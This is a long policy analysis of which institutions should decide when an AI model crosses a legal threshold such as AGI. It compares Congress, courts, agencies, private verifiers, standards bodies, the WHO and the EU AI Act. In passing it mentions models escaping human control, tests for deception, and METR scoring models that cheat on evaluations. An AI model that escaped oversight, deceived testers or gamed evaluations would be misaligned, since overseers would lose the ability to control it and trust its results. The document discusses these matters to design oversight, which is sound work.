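S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, would require congressional approval for a new definition of superintelligence. A vote in Congress would give the definition a legitimacy that no official could. The case for a vote is strongest when breaking the law can lead to prison, because elected representatives should decide what counts as a serious crime.

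A legislature would decide more slowly and with less expertise. Scherer points out that only the members of the relevant committee hear its expert witnesses, and that even they have little time for any one subject. After the 2012 elections, the Democrats' House campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and similar calls, about twice as long as it expected them to spend on hearings and votes. Lobbyists have plenty of time to explain AI to legislators, and the best-informed lobbyists often work for developers.

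Legislators also tend to act after a disaster. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which the government created in response to the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon. A definition of AGI that Congress updates only after a catastrophe would have failed at its main purpose.

Legislators can write a definition quickly. Sanders and Casar revised theirs within three weeks in September. But a revision that needs both chambers and the president's signature can fail because one senator delays it or Congress is busy with the budget. The old definition then stays in force, even if everyone agrees it is out of date.

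A statute could reverse this default by letting the agency's definition take effect unless Congress votes it down. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already works this way for most federal rules. Congress has a limited period to cancel a rule by a simple majority in each chamber, although the president can veto the cancellation. Congress would keep a say, but its inaction would no longer block an update. This approach would suit a testing requirement better than the definition of a crime.

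Congress can't judge individual companies itself. The Constitution prohibits bills of attainder, which are laws that single out people for punishment without a trial. If a finding of superintelligence leads to prison or forced dissolution, someone other than the legislature has to make it.

### When Musk asked a court to find AGI

On 29 February 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI and asked a California state court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint relied partly on "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI.

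No court is known to have ruled on Musk's original question. He withdrew the case in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He brought a new suit in federal court that August, but the trial in spring 2026 was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the jury did not have to decide whether any model was AGI.

The episode shows how much a court's involvement depends on who sues. Musk chose the question, the model and the time, and he could drop the case when he liked. He was not a party to Microsoft's licence, so a judge might have refused to interpret it for him. By the time of the trial, GPT-4 was three years old and commercially irrelevant. A court can still settle a dispute over money owed under an old contract, but under a safety law the decision has to be made while the model is new.

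### How a judge reviewed MetLife's designation

Courts have a more natural role in checking a decision that an agency has already made. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, can put a large financial company under stricter supervision if its distress could threaten the stability of the financial system. Like AGI, this is a technical category with large consequences and no simple measurement. In December 2014 the Council voted nine to one to place the insurer MetLife in this category. The dissenter was the only voting member whom the law requires to be an expert on insurance.

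MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. She did not decide for herself whether MetLife was dangerous, and she rejected its argument that the law didn't cover it. The designation failed because of how the Council had reached it:

- The Council's own guidance promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the effects, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
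- It did not estimate the losses that MetLife's distress would cause other firms, although its guidance required severe damage to the wider economy.
- It refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

An AI agency could easily make the same mistakes. Suppose the agency promised in its guidance to consider how likely a model is to escape human control, then designated a model as AGI by assuming an escape and describing the consequences. The developer could make almost the same argument as MetLife. The agency could avoid this by following its guidance or explaining why the guidance had changed.

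A court can reasonably require an agency to estimate how likely an insurer is to fail and what losses would follow, because the agency can study the insurer's audited accounts and a long history of failed competitors. Such estimates are much harder to make for a kind of machine that has never existed. If judges required a confident number, an agency could never act on a new danger. Congress should therefore specify that the agency may act on reasonable suspicion, at least for temporary measures, without proving that a disaster is likely.

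The ruling came 15 months after the designation. AI models took about 14 months to go from solving almost none of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier to saturating it. Unless a restriction stayed in force during the lawsuit, the developer could release the model and its successor before the court ruled.

Review of this kind also protects developers more than the public. A developer that an agency wrongly restricts has an obvious injury and the money to sue. If the agency wrongly clears a model, a member of the public would have to show a concrete personal injury to sue, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts presume that they can't review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. The threat of a lawsuit thus encourages an agency to clear borderline models, and developers have a financial interest in the same outcome. Congress could reduce the imbalance by requiring the agency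 to publish a finding, by a deadline, on whether each covered model has crossed the threshold, and by allowing outsiders to challenge a finding that it hasn't.

What a company could expect from the statute's test depended on who was president, even though the test itself did not change. The government appealed in the MetLife case, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018. In 2019 the Council adopted guidance that required it to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress. In 2023, under President Biden, it removed both requirements.

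### When the government has its own stake

A government can have a conflict of interest even if no official owns shares in a developer. It may want a powerful system for its own army or spies, or want domestic companies to beat foreign ones. Either aim gives it a reason not to find that a domestic model has crossed a legal threshold. It could also use a vague threshold against a company that had criticised it.

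The US government has stated these aims openly. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that leadership in AI would promote American security and "dominance across many domains". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that his June 2026 order, under which the National Security Agency selects covered frontier models, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's head said its mission was to use the technology to ensure "decisive military superiority", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

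Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. A week later he ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, for now gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in federal law. That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which includes spam filters.

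A word that covers both a spam filter and Astra cannot mark a threshold. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the order changes no statute, imposes no duties on companies and carries no penalty. But the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a permanent definition for Congress to enact, and did not require the proposal to be public. If Congress adopted a very broad definition, a later law restricting "superintelligence" would have to redefine the word or risk covering almost all software.

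The order also shows that a politician might choose a definition for reasons unrelated to safety. Trump wants a name that improves the technology's poor public image, according to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (The Straits Times, 2026). He has since announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. The Commission could press companies to use it through guidance and questions about their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and could face a First Amendment challenge. In this case, the slow procedures that hamper a safety agency would protect companies from a president's arbitrary demand.

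### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes a task force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, the public and operators of critical infrastructure. It answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role. It has no announced power to test a model, declare that one has crossed a threshold or block a release.

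If Congress gave the Force the power to decide what counts as AGI, the decision would be badly exposed to political pressure. Trump wants the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Force's members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that Congress designed to be independent of the president. Another member, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The members have useful knowledge of intelligence, markets and technology companies, but nobody on the announced list has the job of arguing for caution.

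The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the department's task force will recommend enforcement priorities and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". If Congress banned superintelligence, the same department would decide whether to prosecute the companies that the administration wants to see win.

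By early December the US government was still relying on the companies to check themselves. Company representatives had met officials to discuss the voluntary accord that Trump signed with six developers and chipmakers in September, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee that will oversee this work to meet by 31 January 2027.

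### The United Nations panel

An international body might be less exposed to one government's ambitions. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The members serve in a personal capacity and publish assessments of existing research.

The panel could report that most of the evidence points to human-level ability in a certain kind of system, and a court or an agency could cite that report. But the panel can't make a developer hand over a model, hear the developer's defence or issue a binding finding. Its mandate also excludes military AI, so it could not assess the systems that governments have the strongest reasons to keep for themselves.

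## Could independent verifiers or a standards body decide?

A private organisation could judge AI models instead. A president can't dismiss its staff, and it can pay engineers more than a government can. But it needs funding, and if that comes from the developer whose model it reviews, it has much of the conflict of interest that developers have when they review their own models.

A verifier's independence depends on who selects, pays, licenses and can dismiss it. If AI developers could hire their own verifiers and replace any that reported unwelcome findings, verifiers would learn which findings brought repeat business, even if the government licensed only qualified ones. Verifiers also need access to the developer's systems, because even an honest verifier can't report on what it isn't allowed to examine.

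### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

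Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a package of changes that ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
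- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

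The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, who misreported on a large scale. These auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges' own readings showed that 59% were above it. The auditors reported readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

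The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so better auditors joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. An honest verifier of AI models might similarly change little if nobody acted on its findings.

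Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

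An AI regulator could copy this package, but the repeat checks would be harder to run. The colleges could put the same instruments in the same chimney, whereas AI evaluators have no equally settled method. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. A regulator would have to fix the scoring rules before paying evaluators for accuracy, or it might reward them for guessing which method the second team would use.

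There are also far fewer AI developers than polluting plants. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A verifier that audits one developer twice a year and falsifies both reports would face only a 36% chance. The regulator could instead repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit. It might also assign verifiers for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for auditors who need time to learn a client's books.

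### The American plan to assign credit raters

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The company issuing the bond usually chooses the agency and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed investments that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings an issuer-funded agency and an investor-funded agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-funded agency had more business at stake.

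In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to complex investments, so that issuers could not shop for a generous agency. The final Dodd–Frank Act told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first and allowed it to choose another solution. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never introduced the assignment system. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives.

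Raters who are assigned clients don't have to compete for them, so they have less reason to do better work than their rivals. Paying raters for accuracy could restore some of that incentive, but it may take years to learn whether a bond rating was right. The same problem would arise with a verdict that an AI model is safe.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. The industry funds FINRA and the SEC supervises it.

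In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that reaches certain scores as "Frontier-class". The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace those that no longer distinguished the best models. This would largely solve the problem of a fixed score in a statute becoming outdated.

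At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological threats, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if it thought one was necessary.

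This verifier would decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for frontier status, and its tests would eventually determine whether the model could be released. Hassabis does not ask it to certify AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

He expects frontier status to carry prestige, which would give developers a reason to seek high scores while review is voluntary. Once failing the review keeps a model off the market, a developer might instead prefer to score just below the frontier threshold, because models below it are exempt.

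The proposal doesn't settle how independent the body would be. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) assumes that developers would have seats too. Hassabis doesn't say who would appoint the board or whether the independent members would have a majority.

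Industry funding would not necessarily recreate the problem with credit raters. An issuer can threaten to take its business to another agency, but a developer could not if a single body reviewed every developer and collected a compulsory fee. Developers could still press together for easier tests. Gujarat's central fund doesn't show how serious that danger is, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

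It is also unsettled who would supervise the new body. Bloomberg reported that the SEC would, and Fortune notes that no other federal agency has explicit statutory power to delegate authority to such organisations and supervise them. The SEC knows little about AI, but giving the job to another agency would probably require a new law.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work within months, ideally before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

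The two designs may be more similar than they look. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought the brokerage was likely to show that a private body could not use that power without government review. A private AI body that could keep models off the market would probably need similar supervision, with a federal official making the final decision.

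### Licensed verifiers in the Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a U.S. House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would keep the developer's own thresholds but add an outside check. Like California's law, it would require each large developer to publish a framework with its own risk thresholds and to assess its models against them. The Commerce Department could choose to set thresholds by regulation, but its power to do so would expire after three years.

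Section 112 would require these developers to hire an independent verification organization. A developer could choose any verifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Audits would be every six months, and nothing in the section stops a developer from switching to a more agreeable verifier between audits.

The section doesn't state who pays, although the requirement to "retain" a verifier suggests that the developer would. The Center would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and make verifiers disclose their sources of funding. It could license only organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry, an awkward condition if AI developers are a verifier's only customers. The Center could limit how much of a verifier's income comes from one client, but that would be difficult with so few large developers.

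The threat of losing a licence would push verifiers to be strict. The Center would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, or if its methods became obsolete, so a verifier could lose all its clients over one careless approval. But the draft would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. In the earlier decision formula for self-review, a licensed verifier would therefore bear very little of the harm M from clearing a dangerous model.

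The access rules are strong. A verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The developer could impose reasonable security measures, but the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. METR had no comparable legal right when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

A verifier would check whether the developer followed its framework and judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. The draft calls safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model might speed up cancer research but has a 1% chance of helping cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people. Testers can help estimate the 1%, but they have no special expertise in deciding whether the research is worth the risk. Scherer wanted legislators to settle such questions of value, but the draft would leave this one to a private firm.

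The verifier's judgement and any recommended corrections would go to the Center, but the judgement would not block a release. If the verifier found a violation that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the attorney general within seven days. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire a verifier or give it access. The section does not list rejecting the verifier's recommendations as a finable violation, but the developer would have to send the Center the verifier's signed opinion of the developer's response.

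Section 102 could make the findings harder to use. It would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity on the basis of information that a company gave the Center about it. Developers may share more if the information can't be used against them. But if a developer voluntarily gave the Center a test result showing that its model could help to make a weapon, officials could not rely on that result to restrict the model.

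The bar might even cover the verifiers' own reports, because the draft defines the protected companies to include organisations that evaluate advanced AI. But the Center is supposed to refer problems in those reports to the attorney general. Congress should settle this conflict before a court has to.

The text is dated 2 June 2026 and has no bill number, so it is a proposal for comment and has no legal force. If Congress enacted it, the verification rules would expire after three years. During those three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI.

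The draft already allows the Center to charge large developers fees to cover its own costs. Congress could bring the draft much closer to the Gujarat experiment with a modest change, by having the Center assign verifiers and letting it pay them from such fees.

### State laws and voluntary promises

California has started to build a verification system but does not require developers to use it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps to select and regulate independent verification organizations. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. A California State Senate press release describes the SB 813 framework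 as voluntary. Verifiers under the framework will assess models and give advice, but their findings will not determine whether a model has crossed a legal threshold.

Under an early version of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. CalMatters reports that legislators later removed this presumption. Without it, developers have less reason to seek a certificate, but also less reason to shop for a lenient verifier.

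Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to requirements much like California's. An audit against a developer's own framework checks whether the developer followed it, so an auditor can truthfully report compliance even if the framework's threshold is too high.

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors the companies hire. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore an auditor's findings without breaking the law. The planned oversight committee might make doing so embarrassing, depending on who sits on it and whether it publishes what it learns.

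In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a short test before release would miss, such as staff ignoring a warning during training. But OpenAI chose the organisations for its programme, and under the terms reported so far, those organisations can only inform and advise the company.

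| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | Who chooses the verifier? | What does the verifier do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first | One body would review every developer | Decides which models are frontier-class and, later, whether they pass |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Yes, if they are large | The developer, from licensed organisations | Checks compliance and judges safeguards |
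| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants one | Assesses and advises |
| White House accord | No | The company | Audits the company's internal controls |
| Embedded evaluators | No | The company | Observe and advise |

None of these verifiers would decide whether a system is AGI, as the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was meant to do.

### Gadinis's case for a private standard

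Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that a private system would be safer than a federal regulator. He starts from the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which arose from the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, and writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A new AI agency, an office with the power to block releases and a standards body under a Treasury official would all have this weakness, because the president could dismiss the person in charge.

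Gadinis argues that the companies' safety frameworks and internal committees already supply much of what regulation needs. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to allow real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies can't supply an outsider's assurance that they followed their own procedures. He wants a written standard that frontier developers must meet and a group of auditors to check that they do.

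His model is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was little more than a club. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had to leave their firms, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no control over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, and the United States has a similar board of its own.

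The appointment veto is worth copying because it would let governments keep an industry lobbyist off an AI standards board without letting them rewrite a threshold to help a favoured company. But the history also shows that a private board depends on public power. The accountants reformed because a government agency refused to accept their rules, and companies follow the American board's standards because the SEC recognises them. If Gadinis is right about *Slaughter*, the SEC now answers to the president, who could press it to withdraw its recognition. The reform also came 28 years after the committee's founding, while an AI threshold can go out of date in a year or two.

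Auditors can misreport results even under a good standard. Gujarat limited plants' particle emissions to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but auditors hired by the plants still misreported emissions. American companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a nonprofit body in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors, but rejected proposals to make companies change auditors regularly. An AI standards board would need the power to decide who assigns and pays the auditors, as well as to write the standard.

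### Capture, scarce experts and a public mandate

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body like FINRA could work but doubt that the usual safeguards would be enough. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They compare industry funding to issuers paying credit rating agencies. FINRA's public board members must outnumber those from industry, but the public members' interests can change, and the board may gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

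One proposal would divide the funding by purpose. Only neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as safe. Developers could pay for testing tools that every evaluator would use. Research institutes and nonprofits with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. This would prevent a developer from using its money to shape the definition, but somebody would still have to find neutral funders willing to pay for years of expensive work.

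The shortage of independent experts may be harder to fix. Many of the people who can properly test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and outside evaluators may hope to join those companies. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid a dispute with it now, even if OpenAI pays her current employer nothing. Nguyen and colleagues propose stable careers, scholarships in return for service and stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Training enough people would take years, so the first verifiers would probably have to borrow staff from the industry they were checking.

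Lack of guaranteed access is the easiest weakness for a law to correct. A company usually decides which models outsiders may test, and it can change that decision at the next release. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit to several years of funding and access together, including access to models they use only internally. A statute could make access compulsory, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft would. But a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for foreign spies. It would also discover dangerous abilities in the models that it could not safely publish, so it would need people with security clearances and a close relationship with the intelligence agencies.

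Even a well-funded and honest body might not be able to give the verdict a legal trigger needs. Nguyen and colleagues think the science of evaluation is too immature to certify a particular model from its results on a particular day. They would rather certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, and describe early findings as provisional. This is sensible for a safety programme, but a court applying an AGI statute would need to know whether a specific model had crossed the threshold, which a certificate for the developer's process would not show.

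A private body would also lack a public mandate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people may not trust a body that measures the risks companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They suggest reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Those seats would bring in more opinions but would not make the board answerable to voters. A board of experts could draft and run a test for AGI, but Congress would still have the stronger claim to attach criminal penalties to the result.

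## How can the trigger, the review and the consequence be given to different bodies?

None of the bodies considered so far is good at the whole job, so a law could give the trigger to one, the review to another and the consequence to a third.

The main reason to divide the work is that people who gain or lose from a consequence, as OpenAI did under its contract with Microsoft, may misjudge whether it is due. Public bodies have stakes too. An agency whose budget would grow if it found a system to be superintelligent has a reason to reach that finding, while a defence ministry that already uses the system has a reason to avoid it. A reviewer whose income and powers do not depend on its findings can still make mistakes, but those mistakes are less likely to favour one side.

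### Proposals to divide the powers

Few published proposals give all three powers to different bodies. Most put a reviewer between the developer and the release but do not specify who acts on the result.

Aguilera Briones compares an AGI definition written by a company with a stake in it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The definition may be technically sound, but the public has reason to distrust it. Aguilera Briones also wants countries to have "definitional sovereignty", the capacity to contest an imported threshold, certify systems against it and revise it. Without that capacity, a country with no frontier developer may have to apply a definition that a foreign company wrote. Aguilera Briones offers a way to examine institutions but doesn't specify which ones to create.

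The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers how developers divide work internally. The code requires companies that sign it to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the system works. Each group must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could stop a product manager from approving her own safety tests, but everyone involved still works for the company that wants to release the model.

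Dario Amodei has recently proposed external controls: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days after a model finishes training, according to Nakanune.ru's *ЕС призвал заключить глобальное соглашение по ИИ* (2026). Anthropic itself now waits 14 days before using a new model. The proposed pause would begin without anyone having to find that a particular model was dangerous, which would remove one dispute. A law would still have to specify which models it covered and who could extend the pause after a bad audit.

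Hungary has proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which cites Politico. Hungary's technology minister also wants the EU to start negotiating an international agreement.

Evaluators achieve little if nobody has to respond to their findings. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds. This is a kind of separation of powers, but often no other body has a duty to consider whether the findings should have consequences. A law that divides the powers should also require each body to respond to the previous one by a deadline.

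### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization divides a comparable decision among advisers, an official and national governments. Under the International Health Regulations, a committee of outside experts advises on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General decides whether it is one and issues recommendations. These aren't binding, so governments decide whether to follow them.

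When experts advise and an official decides, the official can overrule the experts in public. In July 2022, nine members of the World Health Organization's emergency committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway and disclosed the split, so it was clear that the decision was his.

But an expected consequence can still influence advisers who don't control it. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee declined three times to recommend a declaration. In June 2019 its acting chair explained that a declaration might lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, which would harm the Congolese without helping to stop the disease. The committee changed its advice in July, almost a year after the outbreak began. Experts judging an AI model might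 similarly hesitate to call it dangerous if they expected politicians to overreact.

The 2009 influenza pandemic is an even closer parallel to the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract. Several governments had agreed to buy vaccines if the WHO declared a pandemic, so its declaration was worth a great deal to drug companies. The WHO kept the names of its committee members secret until the pandemic was over, and critics alleged that experts with ties to industry had influenced the WHO. An outside review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but the secrecy had made the allegation hard to answer. An AI review body should publish its members' names and interests before it gives a verdict.

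The comparison has limits because an AI reviewer usually needs the developer's cooperation to see the evidence. A virus has no owner with lawyers and trade secrets, and laboratories in many countries can study the same sample.

### The EU's procedure, step by step

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed enacted procedure of this kind. Its trigger is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" rather than AGI. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

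The procedure has these main steps:

- **Classification.** Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations.
- **Notice.** The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, under the European Commission's *Article 52*. Providers allocate computing power before training starts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so they can often give notice early.
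- **Rebuttal.** The provider can argue in its notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. It has to substantiate this, and the Commission rejects the argument if it fails to.
- **Alert.** Article 68 creates a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI providers. Under Article 90 of the *EU AI Act*, the panel can send a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51.
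- **Designation.** The Commission can designate a model after an alert or on its own initiative, even if the model is below the compute line. It considers test results, the number of users and other criteria. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.
- **Reassessment.** A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months.
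- **Evaluation.** Article 92 lets the Commission test a model when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.
- **Measures and fines.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

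The provider can challenge these decisions in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They are more cautious about replacing the Commission's judgement on complex technical questions with their own.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical details of evaluations and proceedings. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and anything else the provider's own employees can use. It can make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't watch the test. It can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether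 to remove them.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft rules had allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, but the Commission may remove other companies' secrets or show the full versions only to the provider's outside lawyers and experts. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

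### How much of this is really separate?

The panel can start the process by issuing an alert, but the Commission selects the panel's members and doesn't have to act on the alert. The Commission also decides on rebuttals, designates models, evaluates them, orders restrictions and imposes fines. It can change the compute threshold and the designation criteria unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The AI Office, which does most of the daily work, is part of the Commission.

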